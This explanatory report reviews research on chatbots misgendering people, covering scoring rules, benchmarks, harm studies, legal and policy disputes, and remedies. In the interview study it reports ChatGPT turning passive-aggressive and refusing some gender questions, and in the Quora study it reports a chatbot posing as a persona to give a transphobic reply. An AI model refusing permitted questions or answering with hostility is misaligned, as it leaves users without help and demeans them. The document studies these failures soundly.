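The software that turns a model's probabilities into text can also affect the result. Che and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In stories about a manager, the probabilities of one such model, LLaDA, favoured a woman as the main character 66% of the time, but only 21% of the stories produced with its default software had a female main character. The software fills in the most predictable blanks first, and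 by the time it reaches the pronoun, the surrounding words tend to suggest a man.

With software that followed the model's probabilities exactly, the stories matched them closely, so the gap between probabilities and text in this case came mainly from the software. These figures don't apply directly to most chatbots, which write from left to right, but chatbots also have settings that can make common words more likely than the model's probabilities do.

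### Which replies count as errors?

Two research teams may score the same text differently. The table shows how three scoring rules treat a reply about Sam when the original text uses "she". The second rule is from the *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, and the third is from ProText, the test of rewritten texts by Kotek and colleagues.

| Scoring rule | Reply uses "they" | Reply has no pronoun | Reply uses "she", then "he" |
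|---|---|---|---|
| Subramonian and colleagues | Error | Correct | Correct |
| GIFI | Error | Error | Partly correct |
| Kotek and colleagues | Correct | Correct | Error |

Each rule makes sense for some purpose. A short reply that repeats Sam's name can be natural, and it would be odd to call that misgendering. But a chatbot that uses pronouns for everyone except people who use "xe" treats those people differently, and counting avoidance as success hides this. The simplest solution is to report replies without pronouns separately.

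Whether "they" is an error for someone who uses "she" depends on whether the text has already given her pronoun. If it hasn't, "they" is a reasonable way to avoid guessing. If she has asked for "she", replacing it with "they" ignores the request, and a trans woman may take it as a refusal to call her a woman. The test in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) has a model describe a speaker's voice and records "he", "she", "they" and no clear pronoun as four separate outcomes, which leaves open whether "they" is an error.

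The main tests also give each person only one set of pronouns, although six of the 19 people in Dev's survey used more than one. If Sam uses both "she" and "they", a text that alternates between them is correct, but a test that accepts only "she" will count each "they" as an error, so its misgendering rates don't apply to Sam.

MISGENDERED is also limited by its use of American names, because a name's usual gender can differ between countries. Andrea, for example, is mostly a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. The test doesn't measure how often a model overrides the stated pronoun of someone whose name is common in Nigeria or Korea. RUFF avoids this problem by identifying people only by their jobs, but users usually give a name.

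### Seven scores in one number

The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* combines seven scores into one number from 0 to 100. Only the first score, pronoun recognition, measures misgendering. Models continue sentences that contain one of 11 sets of pronouns, and the researchers check whether the models keep using the same set.

Three other scores show whether the continuations differ in positivity, toxicity or content when only the pronoun in the prompt changes. Two more measure which pronouns a model chooses for a friend with a certain job, or with a certain personality, hobby or favourite colour. The last compares a model's accuracy on maths problems that differ only in the pronoun. The index is the plain average of the seven scores, multiplied by 100.

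The researchers tested 22 models between July 2024 and May 2025. The table shows the overall index and four of the seven scores for some of these models.

| Model | Pronoun recognition | Similar content | Pronouns for jobs | Maths | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 73 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 70 |
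| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 67 |
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 55 |
| Vicuna | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 49 |

Claude 4 scored highest on pronoun recognition but had a lower index than the older Claude 3 Haiku. One reason is that Claude 4 strongly favoured "she" for people with jobs. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the same index as Claude 4 but a much lower recognition score, partly because almost half of its continuations had no pronoun. Subramonian and colleagues would have counted continuations without pronouns as correct.

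The recognition score itself can mislead. Its formula is

Score = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the model's average accuracy across the 11 sets of pronouns, and σ is the standard deviation, or how much accuracy varies between them. A model that got each set right 10% of the time would have no variation and a perfect score of 1. A model that got "he", "she" and "they" right every time and the eight neopronouns right half the time would score about 0.74, although it was more accurate with every pronoun. The maths score uses the same formula, so Llama 2 scored 0.81 while solving only 14% of the problems.

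A model gets the best job and stereotype scores by using different pronouns equally often, including neopronouns. No model wrote a neopronoun unless the prompt had already used one, so none came close to this ideal. The paper is also inconsistent about these scores. In the main text, a high stereotype score means a model is fair, which fits the formula, but in an appendix it is a sign of bias. The paper also reports a job score of 0.08 for two models, although the lowest value possible with the printed formula is about 0.09.

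The index also leaves out some models that handled the task badly. The researchers excluded DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 because it kept commenting on the sentences instead of continuing them. For example, it flagged the mismatch when a prompt used "his" for someone called Sophia. Users would want to know about this behavior, even if it is inconvenient for a test.

Averaging hides disagreements like these, which aren't unique to misgendering. In *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Asgari, Wu and colleagues applied seven measures of bias to eight language models and also found disagreement. They warn that a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another.

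### What can a reader conclude from a published rate?

A misgendering rate of 5% describes one model on one set of texts under one scoring rule. It doesn't mean the model misgenders 5% of its users, or that someone who uses "xe" has a 5% chance of being misgendered. If a model were always right with "he" and "she" and always wrong with "xe", its overall rate would be 2% on a test where 2% of the items used "xe", and 25% on a test where 25% did. A separate rate for each pronoun is therefore much more useful than an overall rate.

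Rates from different tests aren't comparable, even for the same model. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 75% accuracy across all 11 sets of pronouns in the free-writing test of the *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, which counted replies without pronouns as failures. A test that counted those replies as correct would probably have given the model a higher score.

If a model gets "he" right nine times in ten and "xe" once in ten on the same test, it almost certainly has a problem with "xe", even if other wording would change the exact rates. A difference of two or three points between models could easily come from the prompts or the scoring. A low misgendering rate on a gap test is weak evidence that a chatbot will write a good letter about Sam. A set of whole letters that people had read, including some that mention a second person, would be better evidence.

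## What harm does misgendering by a chatbot do, and who disputes it?

Transgender people tend to feel worse on days when others misgender them or otherwise dismiss their gender, and often on the next day too. No study seems to have measured how people feel after a chatbot does the same. Most of what researchers know about chatbots comes from interviews with users and close reading of the chatbots' answers. Some people deny that calling a trans woman "he" is a mistake, so the dispute is partly about what counts as harm.

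### When people do the misgendering

The best evidence on timing comes from *Daily experiences of minority stress and mental health* (Puckett, Dyar and colleagues, 2023), a diary study that followed 167 transgender and gender-diverse people through 56 days of surveys. The surveys asked about mood and about "gender nonaffirmation", which means other people failing to recognise someone's gender and includes misgendering.

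Participants reported more negative and anxious moods on days with nonaffirmation of their gender. They also reported a more negative mood the next day and more symptoms of anxiety and depression the following week.

The researchers compared each person's days with their other days, so differences in personality or upbringing can't explain the result. Something else that changes from day to day could, such as a visit to hostile relatives, which might bring both misgendering and an argument that upsets the person for the rest of the week. The study therefore supports a causal effect but doesn't prove one. Its participants were mostly white (82%) and had an average age of 25.

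Isolation seemed to explain part of the link between nonaffirmation and how people felt later. If misgendering hurts partly by isolating people, a chatbot's mistake may do less harm than a colleague's. This may not hold for someone who relies on a chatbot for company.

Other studies are weaker because they surveyed people only once. *Minority stressors and their associations with severe psychological distress among gender-diverse people* combined two such surveys, with 363 respondents in total. It examined "identity invalidation", such as misgendering, alongside rejection by family and threats of harm. These often happen to the same people, so it is hard to tell how much of their distress comes from misgendering alone.

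### Do chosen names protect mental health?

Several studies look at names, which are easier to ask about than pronouns. In *Chosen Name Use Is Linked to Reduced Depressive Symptoms*, Russell, Pollitt and colleagues (2018) asked 129 transgender and gender-nonconforming young people in three US cities which settings they could use their chosen name in. Those who could use it in more settings had fewer symptoms of depression, even after the researchers allowed for personal characteristics and social support. According to Gender Inclusive Biology's *Using chosen names reduces odds of depression and suicide in transgender youths*, people who could use the name in even one setting had 29% fewer suicidal thoughts.

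Morandini, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Is Social Gender Transition Associated with Mental Health Status*, found no clear association between a changed name and mood disorders, anxiety disorders or past suicide attempts among patients at a specialist gender clinic in London. They examined the records of 357 children and adolescents with gender dysphoria, 214 of whom had changed their name at least partly. Clinicians made the diagnoses, whereas most earlier studies of children relied on reports from parents or the children themselves. But the clinic had referrals for 774 patients, and the researchers had to leave out more than half, mainly because records or diagnoses were missing.

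Both results could be right. Russell's team asked where people could use their name, while the London records show only whether a patient had changed it. A boy whose school ignores his new name would still be counted in the London records as having changed it. Very distressed patients might also change their names sooner, which would hide any benefit.

An Australian study of trans young people, *Mental health and wellbeing outcomes*, also found mixed results. Those who had changed their gender legally scored 2.7 points lower on a distress scale that runs from 10 to 50, and those who had transitioned medically scored 1.6 points lower. Social transition, which usually includes a new name and pronouns, was not significantly linked to distress. People who are coping well may find legal paperwork easier, so the legal change may not have caused even the largest difference.

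The evidence is therefore stronger for a bad day or week after misgendering than for a lasting effect on mental illness. Neither the London study nor the Australian one measured how often misgendering happened, so they don't show that it is harmless.

### What changes when a chatbot does it?

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to software. A chatbot that writes "he" about Sam isn't expressing contempt, and Sam may treat the mistake as a bug. But the user may pass the text on to others. If a reference letter uses "she" for a trans man, the new employer may do the same, and may learn that he is transgender before he chooses to tell them.

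*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 25 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week. Nine were non-binary or transgender, eight were cisgender women and eight were cisgender men. Speaking from memory, one participant reported something close to misgendering, saying that ChatGPT kept replacing their androgynous name with women's names. Another, also speaking from memory, said that ChatGPT's tone became passive-aggressive once it had recognised their non-binary identity, and that it refused to answer some questions about gender.

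Most of each interview was about stories that the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, had written in February 2024. The researchers had asked for stories about buying a car, going through college, applying for jobs and having an experience. In each request, the main character was "a man", "a woman", "a non-binary person" or "a person". ChatGPT wrote ten stories for each combination of topic and character, 160 in all.

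The chatbot used "they" consistently for the non-binary characters, so it didn't misgender them. But it often built the plot around their gender. In the 40 stories about non-binary people, the researchers counted 13 instances of misgendering as a challenge the characters faced. One character liked a car because it could "accommodate diverse needs", like their own fluid identity. The male characters' problems were mostly about work, such as unemployment and rejection emails.

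Non-binary and transgender participants called these stories condescending, stereotypical and written from a cisgender point of view. One said a story turned its character into "an object of struggle". Another worried that readers who aren't trans would conclude that trans people are oversensitive. Many of the women and men also thought the stories focused too much on gender. Most of the women weren't offended, though, and two of the men saw nothing wrong.

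When the prompt specified only "a person", ChatGPT used "she" in 22 stories, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in three. It never used "they", though it could clearly use the word for one person. Some non-binary participants liked the neutral prompt for avoiding stereotypes about them, but three found the lack of diversity in the stories offensive.

### Why would people who notice bias trust the answers?

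Gaba and colleagues also asked participants to rate how much they trusted ChatGPT's performance (whether it is reliable and competent) and its morality (whether it is benevolent, transparent and ethical).

Men trusted ChatGPT's performance and morality the most. Non-binary and transgender participants trusted its performance more than women did, but trusted its morality about as little as women did. Someone can find ChatGPT useful for fixing code and still expect it to write badly about people like them. Each group had only eight or nine people, so a few unusual participants could have changed the order.

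The recruitment also excluded anyone who distrusted ChatGPT enough to avoid it. The Advocate's *Can queer people trust AI?* reports a study in which trans participants held more negative opinions of AI than cisgender people did. Regular users of one chatbot may well rate its reliability more favorably than people in general rate AI as a whole.

Participants' trust fell after the interviews. They had just spent about an hour discussing bias, so they may have reconsidered their views or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

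### When identity displaces the question

Models newer than GPT-3.5 still bring up gender and sexuality too readily. *Unequal Voices* (2025) compares what models, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, write about queer people, people described as not queer, and people with no label. The models mentioned pronouns and misgendering more often when writing about queer people, including in reassurances that they would respect someone's pronouns. When they wrote as the queer person, they brought up discrimination and conflict more often.

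Some of this is reasonable, since queer people do face discrimination and some want to talk about it. It becomes a problem when the user wants help with something else. *Unequal Voices* compares it to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which a transgender patient sees a doctor about an unrelated complaint and has to answer questions about transition.

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives a serious example from mental health, although it concerns sexual orientation rather than gender. A user asked about hearing voices and about medication. The model assumed a sexual identity the user had never mentioned and answered about that instead. This doesn't seem to have been typical, and the study found disclosing an identity didn't lead models to refuse to help.

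### Real questions about trans people

Users also ask chatbots about transgender people in general. *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and six colleagues, tested ChatGPT and Llama with such questions from Quora, a public question-and-answer site. Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you* (2026) adds details from Michael Ann DeVito, one of the seven researchers. The team used 825 questions and tested the chatbots in late 2023.

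The chatbots gave mostly supportive answers to mostly hostile questions, which is evidence against the idea that a chatbot simply matches the asker's attitude. Their answers were good on simple questions, such as how to use "they", worse on complicated ones, and worst on medical topics.

About 12% of the answers were openly transphobic. In one, the chatbot described itself as a 60-year-old Black woman and gave a hostile reply that had little to do with the question, perhaps because it was imitating a forum post. More often the hostility was subtle. Many supportive answers contained outdated or disputed claims, which DeVito attributes to old training text.

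The researchers judged the answers by reading and discussing them, using their own knowledge of trans communities. Cisgender team members sometimes missed hostility that trans members noticed, and trans members didn't always agree with one another, so another team might count subtle cases differently. The disagreement is still a useful finding, because developers rely on people's ratings in post-training. If most raters are cisgender, they may approve answers that trans readers would recognise as hostile.

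### Errors that nobody else sees

If a newspaper prints something misleading about trans people, readers can complain and other journalists can respond. In QueerAF's *In the 'room of one' that AI chats create* (2026), the researcher Kyle Taylor argues that chatbots remove this check because only the user sees the answer.

Taylor gives the example of Maureen, an invented mother in England whose child has just come out as trans. The school requires the child to use either the toilets for their sex recorded at birth or a separate one. QueerAF put Maureen's question to Google's Gemini in its audit. Gemini replied that the rule was completely normal and advised her to focus on whether the separate toilet was practical, rather than object to the rule. Gemini may have been right that the rule is normal, but Taylor is concerned that the advice discourages a parent from objecting and that no one else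 is in the conversation to suggest otherwise.

The audit shows that outsiders can find such problems by asking the same questions. It rated four in five answers fully accurate, which was better than Taylor expected. But an audit can't reproduce every private conversation, and a chatbot's answer can depend on what the user said earlier. In QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026), the anthropologist Mary L. Gray says that when a model repeats a judgment to many users, it becomes harder to see who made it.

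Private chats can also help. Someone who is embarrassed to ask a trans colleague about pronouns can ask a chatbot, and the Quora study suggests a simple question would probably get a decent answer. None of these sources measured whether people's views of trans people changed after using a chatbot.

### Whose account of gender should a chatbot follow?

Many trans people and researchers think a chatbot should use whatever pronoun a person has stated. One reason is respect. *Beyond She and He*, a paper on the effects of gender-neutral pronouns, reports that hearing the right pronoun can give non-binary people a sense of authenticity, pride and confidence. Another reason is practical, since a chatbot usually has no information about the person's body but does have the pronoun in the user's message.

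Others think that sex decides which pronoun is correct. The view of sex behind this position appears in a US executive order of January 2025, *Defending Women from Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth to the Federal Government*, which states that everyone is either male or female, that nobody can change sex, and that gender identity can't replace sex as a category. The order concerns federal policy rather than chatbots. But if its premises are right and "she" means a female person, calling a trans woman "she" is false even if the person has asked for it.

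The argument depends on what "she" means. People who follow stated pronouns treat the word more like a name, which identifies someone without describing their body. Everyday usage doesn't settle the question. Speakers choose pronouns without checking anyone's anatomy, but many would say they infer sex from appearance and would switch if they learned they were wrong.

Some people object to any rule that requires them to use a person's chosen pronouns, because it makes them express a belief they reject. In *Meriwether v. Hartop* (2021), a US appeals court allowed a professor to sue the university that had disciplined him for refusing, on religious grounds, to call a trans student "she". The court accepted that pronouns can carry a message about whether gender can differ from sex. In *Forstater v. CGD Europe*, also in 2021, a British employment appeal tribunal ruled that the law protects the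 belief that sex can't change, but added that this doesn't let people misgender trans people with impunity.

The objection is weaker for a chatbot than for a professor, because software has no conscience to violate, but it still matters for users. Suppose a user asks a chatbot only to shorten a message that calls a trans woman "he". Changing the pronoun to "she" would make the message say something the user didn't write, while keeping "he" would repeat the misgendering. A rule about following stated identity doesn't fully resolve this, because the user and the woman want different things.

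Most requests are easier. If a user says that Sam uses "xe" and asks for a letter, writing "xe" does what the user asked and doesn't make anyone express a belief against their will. Someone who thinks pronouns follow sex can still call the letter inaccurate, but there seems to be little reason for the chatbot to overrule both Sam and the user.

### Should a chatbot present both views?

Another proposal is for chatbots to explain both views of gender and let users decide. DeVito objects that this falsely suggests that well-supported facts are in dispute. She says a chatbot would describe the evidence for gender-affirming care, then add that the user has a right to disagree. She considers the science settled and points to very high satisfaction with gender-affirming procedures. The team's paper recommends giving up "value-neutral" answers because presenting all sides can validate transphobia.

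In PinkNews' *We asked seven AI tools to list ‘pros and cons’ of transphobia* (2025), the AI search tool Perplexity listed clearer legal definitions and simpler rules based on birth sex among the advantages. PinkNews had asked for advantages, so the answer is little evidence of what chatbots say unprompted. But Perplexity could have explained why some people favour such rules without presenting them as benefits of prejudice.

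The main reply to DeVito is that some questions are more "settled" than others. Morandini and colleagues describe how clinicians disagree about children who want to live as another gender. Some favour following the child's lead, while others prefer to delay, partly because they worry that an early change could make the child's dysphoria more likely to persist. Some of the studies the team reviewed linked living as another gender to better mental health, while others found no link. A chatbot that called this question settled would mislead a parent such as Maureen.

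Experiments can't settle other questions, such as whether "woman" in a law should refer to sex or gender identity. A company that trained its chatbot to give only one answer would promote it to a huge number of people, and could later switch to the opposite answer. A chatbot can reasonably describe both positions on such questions, while stating plainly what the evidence shows on factual ones.

A chatbot can explain both sides of the debate over gender to a user who asks "What is a woman?", but in a letter about Sam it has to choose between "xe" and "he" or avoid pronouns altogether. People who disagree about what a chatbot should say about gender could still agree on which pronoun it should use in a letter.

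### What have governments and developers done?

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it associates with bias. One of its examples is a model that said a user shouldn't misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the requirements into their contracts.

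The order applies only to government purchases and doesn't prescribe pronouns. It makes an exception for ideological judgments that a user has prompted. Writing "xe" at a user's request therefore seems compatible with the order, but stating unprompted that trans women are women might not be. "Neutral" is a strange word for a rule that names one side's ideas as the bias to avoid. Companies that sell the same model to agencies and the public could apply the federal rules to both.

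Developers' own rules tend to be more general. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to take an objective point of view by default. On subjects with several perspectives, they should describe the significant ones fairly and indicate how much support each has. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic calls for balanced information on contested questions and neutral wording, but also warns against false balance. DeVito and her critics could accept these principles and still disagree about which questions are contested. They could also disagree about wording, since "trans woman" and "biological male" can each seem neutral to one side and loaded to the other.

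Courts and tribunals have more experience with misgendering by people than by chatbots. The Advocate's *A nonbinary patient needed bloodwork. Lab staff demanded a gender they weren’t* (2026) reports that the British Columbia Human Rights Tribunal ordered the laboratory company LifeLabs and a subsidiary to compensate three patients for incidents in 2019. The tribunal awarded them a total of 32,000 Canadian dollars for injury to their dignity, feelings and self-respect, plus money for lost wages and expert evidence.

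The case involved more than a wrong pronoun. Staff said they wouldn't draw blood from Noa Moses, who is non-binary, unless Moses chose "male" or "female", and questioned Moses about gender where other patients could hear. Devan Snow, who is transgender, also had to discuss gender within earshot of the waiting room, and LifeLabs kept Snow's sex assigned at birth on file. A chatbot calling someone "he" in a draft is very different from this treatment, but one that handles bookings and rejects anyone who won't choose "male" or "female" would be much more similar.

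In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable after the chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information about fares, rejecting the argument that the company wasn't responsible for what its chatbot did. The case was about negligence rather than discrimination, so it doesn't settle what would happen if a company's chatbot misgendered a customer.

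## What reduces misgendering?

Telling a chatbot which pronouns a person uses has the best direct evidence of any remedy. Training a model on more text that uses neopronouns also helps, at least in small models. Researchers have tested most other remedies by measuring stereotypes or the gender a model assumes, and a model can improve on either measure and still use the wrong pronouns for someone.

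### Adding and rewriting text

Developers can make a pronoun more common in training text by collecting more pages that use it or by rewriting pages they already have. *GeNRe* (2025), which presents a rewriting system for French, defines gender rewriting as producing another version of a sentence that removes gender, uses an inclusive form or switches to a different gender. Similar systems exist for English, Arabic, German and Portuguese.

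*Tokenization Matters* tested this remedy directly on pronouns. Putting "xe" into biographies made a small model much better at using it, but somewhat worse at using "he" and "she". The gain depended heavily on keeping each neopronoun as a single token. *Learning from the Outliers* (Ovalle, 2024) reports this for every model size tested.

Rewriting a man's biography to replace "he" with "xe" shows a model how the pronoun works in a sentence, but not what people who use it are like. Deleting hostile text is a less certain remedy, since one small model trained on some of it was easier to correct afterwards.

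### Further training on text about queer people

In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) tried adding text about the missing groups. They first built a test of stereotypes by surveying 295 LGBTQ+ adults about prejudices that had harmed them. They turned the answers into 182 phrases, such as "are sinful", and combined these with names, sentence templates and nine identity groups to make 45,540 pairs of sentences.

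The two sentences in each pair differ only in the identity they mention. In one pair, the first sentence accuses transgender people of faking their identity and the second accuses cisgender people of it. The researchers calculated the probability a model assigns to the words that the two sentences share. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which those words are more probable in the sentence about LGBTQ+ people, so the ideal score is 50.

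All 20 models in the study scored above 50, with an average of 66.5. Felkner and colleagues then continued training 16 of them, once on about 119,000 news articles about LGBTQ+ issues and once on 4.3 million tweets. The average fell to 57.2 with the news and 49.5 with the tweets. (The paper gives slightly larger drops, because the figures for one model don't add up.)

The average of 49.5 is close to the ideal 50 only because eight of the 16 models scored below 50, which offset the high scores. The largest GPT-2 model fell to 36.7, so it now usually applied the stereotypes to straight and cisgender people. Further training on the news articles worsened one model's score by almost nine points. Further training also helped less with stereotypes about some smaller groups, including non-binary people.

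The researchers conclude that text by queer people works better than news about them. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they selected the tweets by hashtags and anti-trans bill numbers, not by who wrote them. Tweets also differ from news in style, which could affect the scores.

*SLAyiNG* reports a smaller test with more carefully chosen text. Its public dataset has 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. Further training on these examples lowered a small Olmo model's WinoQueer score for every identity group. The model also got better at predicting queer slang, but this is less surprising because the training and test sentences came from the same dataset.

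The same paper compares models trained on 25 corpora. Those with less bias on WinoQueer tended to be worse at predicting queer slang, though the correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance. A developer who looked only at the bias score might choose a model that handles queer users' own language badly.

### Repeating the test in German and Dutch

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) repeated the experiment in German with eight models. They translated WinoQueer and also wrote 387 new sentence pairs based on the experiences of 103 German-speaking queer people. For further training, they used 2,208 posts from queer-friendly servers on the social network Mastodon and queer-themed articles from the left-wing newspaper *taz*.

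The average score fell by 1.3 points on the translated test and by 9.6 on the new one. Scores can miss 50 by being too high or too low, so the table also shows the models' average distance from 50. The figures come from each model's published overall score.

| Test and added text | Average score | Average distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| English, news | 66.5 → 57.2 | 16.5 → 9.2 |
| English, tweets | 66.5 → 49.5 | 16.5 → 7.5 |
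| German, translated pairs | 49.1 → 47.8 | 5.0 → 9.5 |
| German, new pairs | 56.3 → 46.7 | 12.5 → 9.8 |

By this measure, the German training helped only a little on the new pairs and made the models more lopsided on the translated ones. The English results still look like a real improvement. The difference may be partly due to the amount of text, since the German models were trained on 4.9 million words and the English ones on more than 4 million sentences. Morch and Braun also suspect that translated sentences don't trigger stereotypes specific to German culture.

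Averages can also hide large differences between groups. Beuk and Spanakis (2026), in *WinoQueer-NL*, built a Dutch version of WinoQueer with the help of 43 queer respondents and tested 13 models. The average score was 50.5, but it was 74.0 for transgender people, 79.0 for non-binary people and 37.0 for gay people. A developer aiming for an overall score of 50 could therefore reach it with a model that still strongly favoured stereotypes about transgender people.

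Beuk and Spanakis warn that scores like these don't reliably predict bias in ordinary use. They are even less reliable for predicting misgendering, because none of the three tests measures whether a model uses the right pronoun, and WinoQueer includes no neopronouns.

### How preference training can strengthen a bias

Post-training, which is meant to make a model more helpful and less harmful, can also strengthen a bias. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) compared four versions of each of four models. The first was the base model. The second had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The third had instead gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The fourth had gone through both.

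The models completed openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier flagged continuations that portrayed the person negatively. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often this happened for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people than for people with a binary gender identity.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
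| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone clearly narrowed the gap in the two Pythia models, barely changed it in the smaller Llama, and more than doubled it in the larger one. After both stages, as is usual for chatbots, the gap was wider than in the base model for three of the four models.

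Many of the newly negative passages were about hardship or rejection. For example, the larger Llama's base version described a proudly bigender person's transition as slow but important. After DPO, the model wrote that the person was living a lie and feared losing a job. It also called the person "her", although the prompt gave no pronoun.

The preference data may partly explain this. The three datasets behind these models contained only about 1,300 examples with the transgender and non-binary terms that Ovalle and colleagues searched for. Most came from Reddit, including debates about transgender athletes. Another dataset included insults and sexual material to show a model what to refuse. DPO trains a model on both the preferred and the rejected answer, while fine-tuning on the same data uses only the preferred one. If that answer repeats a stereotype, the model learns to imitate it. The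 researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the data.

They did measure what DPO had rewarded, by comparing the probability of a sentence before and after it:

Reward = log [ P(after) / P(before) ]

If DPO doubles a sentence's probability, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers calculated this reward for 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences from WinoQueer, which differed only in whether they were about gender-diverse people. If DPO had treated both groups alike, the sentence about gender-diverse people would have had the higher reward in about half of the pairs. It had the higher reward in 51% to 92% of pairs, depending on the model, and the share was clearly above half in seven of the eight models that had gone through DPO.

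This suggests that the training favoured stigma, but the figure would also rise if DPO made a model more likely to mention transgender people in any sentence, kind or hostile. Running the same comparison on harmless sentences would distinguish between these explanations.

### Which stage changed Olmo 3?

Olmo 3's developers released the model as it stood after each training stage, so researchers can see when a bias changes. Gadhia and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter version for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that it wrote about a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times as high after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 3.14 times as high after the last stage, which used tasks that a program can check. If the base model had written about a woman half the time,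 the later versions would have done so 70%, 73% and 76% of the time.

Most of the change therefore appeared at the first stage, and it was towards women. The later increases are uncertain because the margins of error overlap. Even the first increase may partly reflect the wording of the prompts, since the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction to write a story.

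The fine-tuning examples don't explain the change either. They contained only 7.7% more words for women than for men, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. The old stereotypes also remained, with secretaries most likely to be women and carpenters least likely.

Writing more women into stories doesn't necessarily reduce misgendering, because a model that now assumes most doctors are women will still be wrong about many of them. The study also treated gender as binary, so it can't show whether any stage made the model better or worse at writing about non-binary people.

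### Switching off parts of a model

Researchers can also change a trained model while it writes. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) describes a search for neurons, small units inside a model, that respond mainly to masculine, feminine or gender-neutral sentences. The researchers then asked the model to rewrite a sentence in one of these forms and switched off the neurons associated with the other two.

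You et al. studied one Llama and one Qwen model and found many of the relevant neurons in the first three layers. They report more precise control than two earlier methods achieved, with fewer words of the wrong gender. But someone still has to tell the software which form to use. The neutral category combines "they" with neutral job titles, so the method doesn't yet help a model choose "xe". It also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

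### Stating pronouns where the model can read them

A user can state a person's pronouns, ideally listing every form, as in "Sam uses xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself." In tests by Tang and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always followed such statements, and worked examples improved weaker models' use of neopronouns.

This takes a few words per request, but someone has to remember to add them. System instructions and memory avoid the need to repeat them. A system instruction is text that a developer writes once and the software places before every conversation, and many chatbots also let users add standing instructions. Memory stores details from earlier conversations and supplies them in later ones.

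Both methods add text to the model's input, so they probably have the same weaknesses as stating pronouns in the prompt. A model can be given Sam's pronoun and still write "she" after a sentence about Sam's manager. A stored note about the user's own pronouns also doesn't help the model refer to Sam correctly unless the user has mentioned Sam before.

### Finding and correcting errors

A second program can check a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. In *MisgenderMender*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024) tested the two steps this requires, detecting misgendering and correcting it. They collected 3,790 posts, comments and AI-written sentences about 30 transgender and non-binary public figures. The checking program received each person's name, gender identity, pronouns and any former name.

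The researchers scored detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really contain misgendering) and recall (the share of misgendering texts that the program flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 was the best at detecting misgendering, with an F1 of 85.3 out of 100 on YouTube comments, 62.6 on posts from X and 55.9 on AI-written text. Its mistakes included misreading quotations and misidentifying whom a pronoun referred to. The AI-written text was hard partly because the researchers chose prompts that would produce difficult sentences.

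Correction went much better. Human reviewers found that 97% of GPT-4's edits fixed the misgendering and 4.6% made unnecessary changes. Most of the edits were to single sentences without context, so a whole letter would be harder to correct.

However good the editor is, it can fix only the misgendering that the detector finds. Suppose precision and recall are both 56%, and a chatbot writes 100 sentences that misgender someone. The detector finds 56 of them and the editor fixes about 54, which leaves 46 wrong. The detector also flags 44 sentences that were fine, and the editor may damage some of those. Models newer than GPT-4 may well do better.

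Hossain and colleagues surveyed 33 gender-diverse Americans about automatically detecting and correcting misgendering. More than three-quarters wanted detection in every kind of text the survey covered. About two-thirds wanted correction of AI-written text, but only half wanted it for social media. Some thought editing people's posts would restrict free speech, and others worried it would make hostile writers look like allies.

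### When "they" is the wrong correction

Some people in the survey suggested that models use "they" or repeat a person's name when that person's pronouns are unknown. But "they" can misgender someone who has asked for "he" or "she", as Kotek and colleagues note, so this fallback works only if the model detects when a text has stated the person's pronouns.

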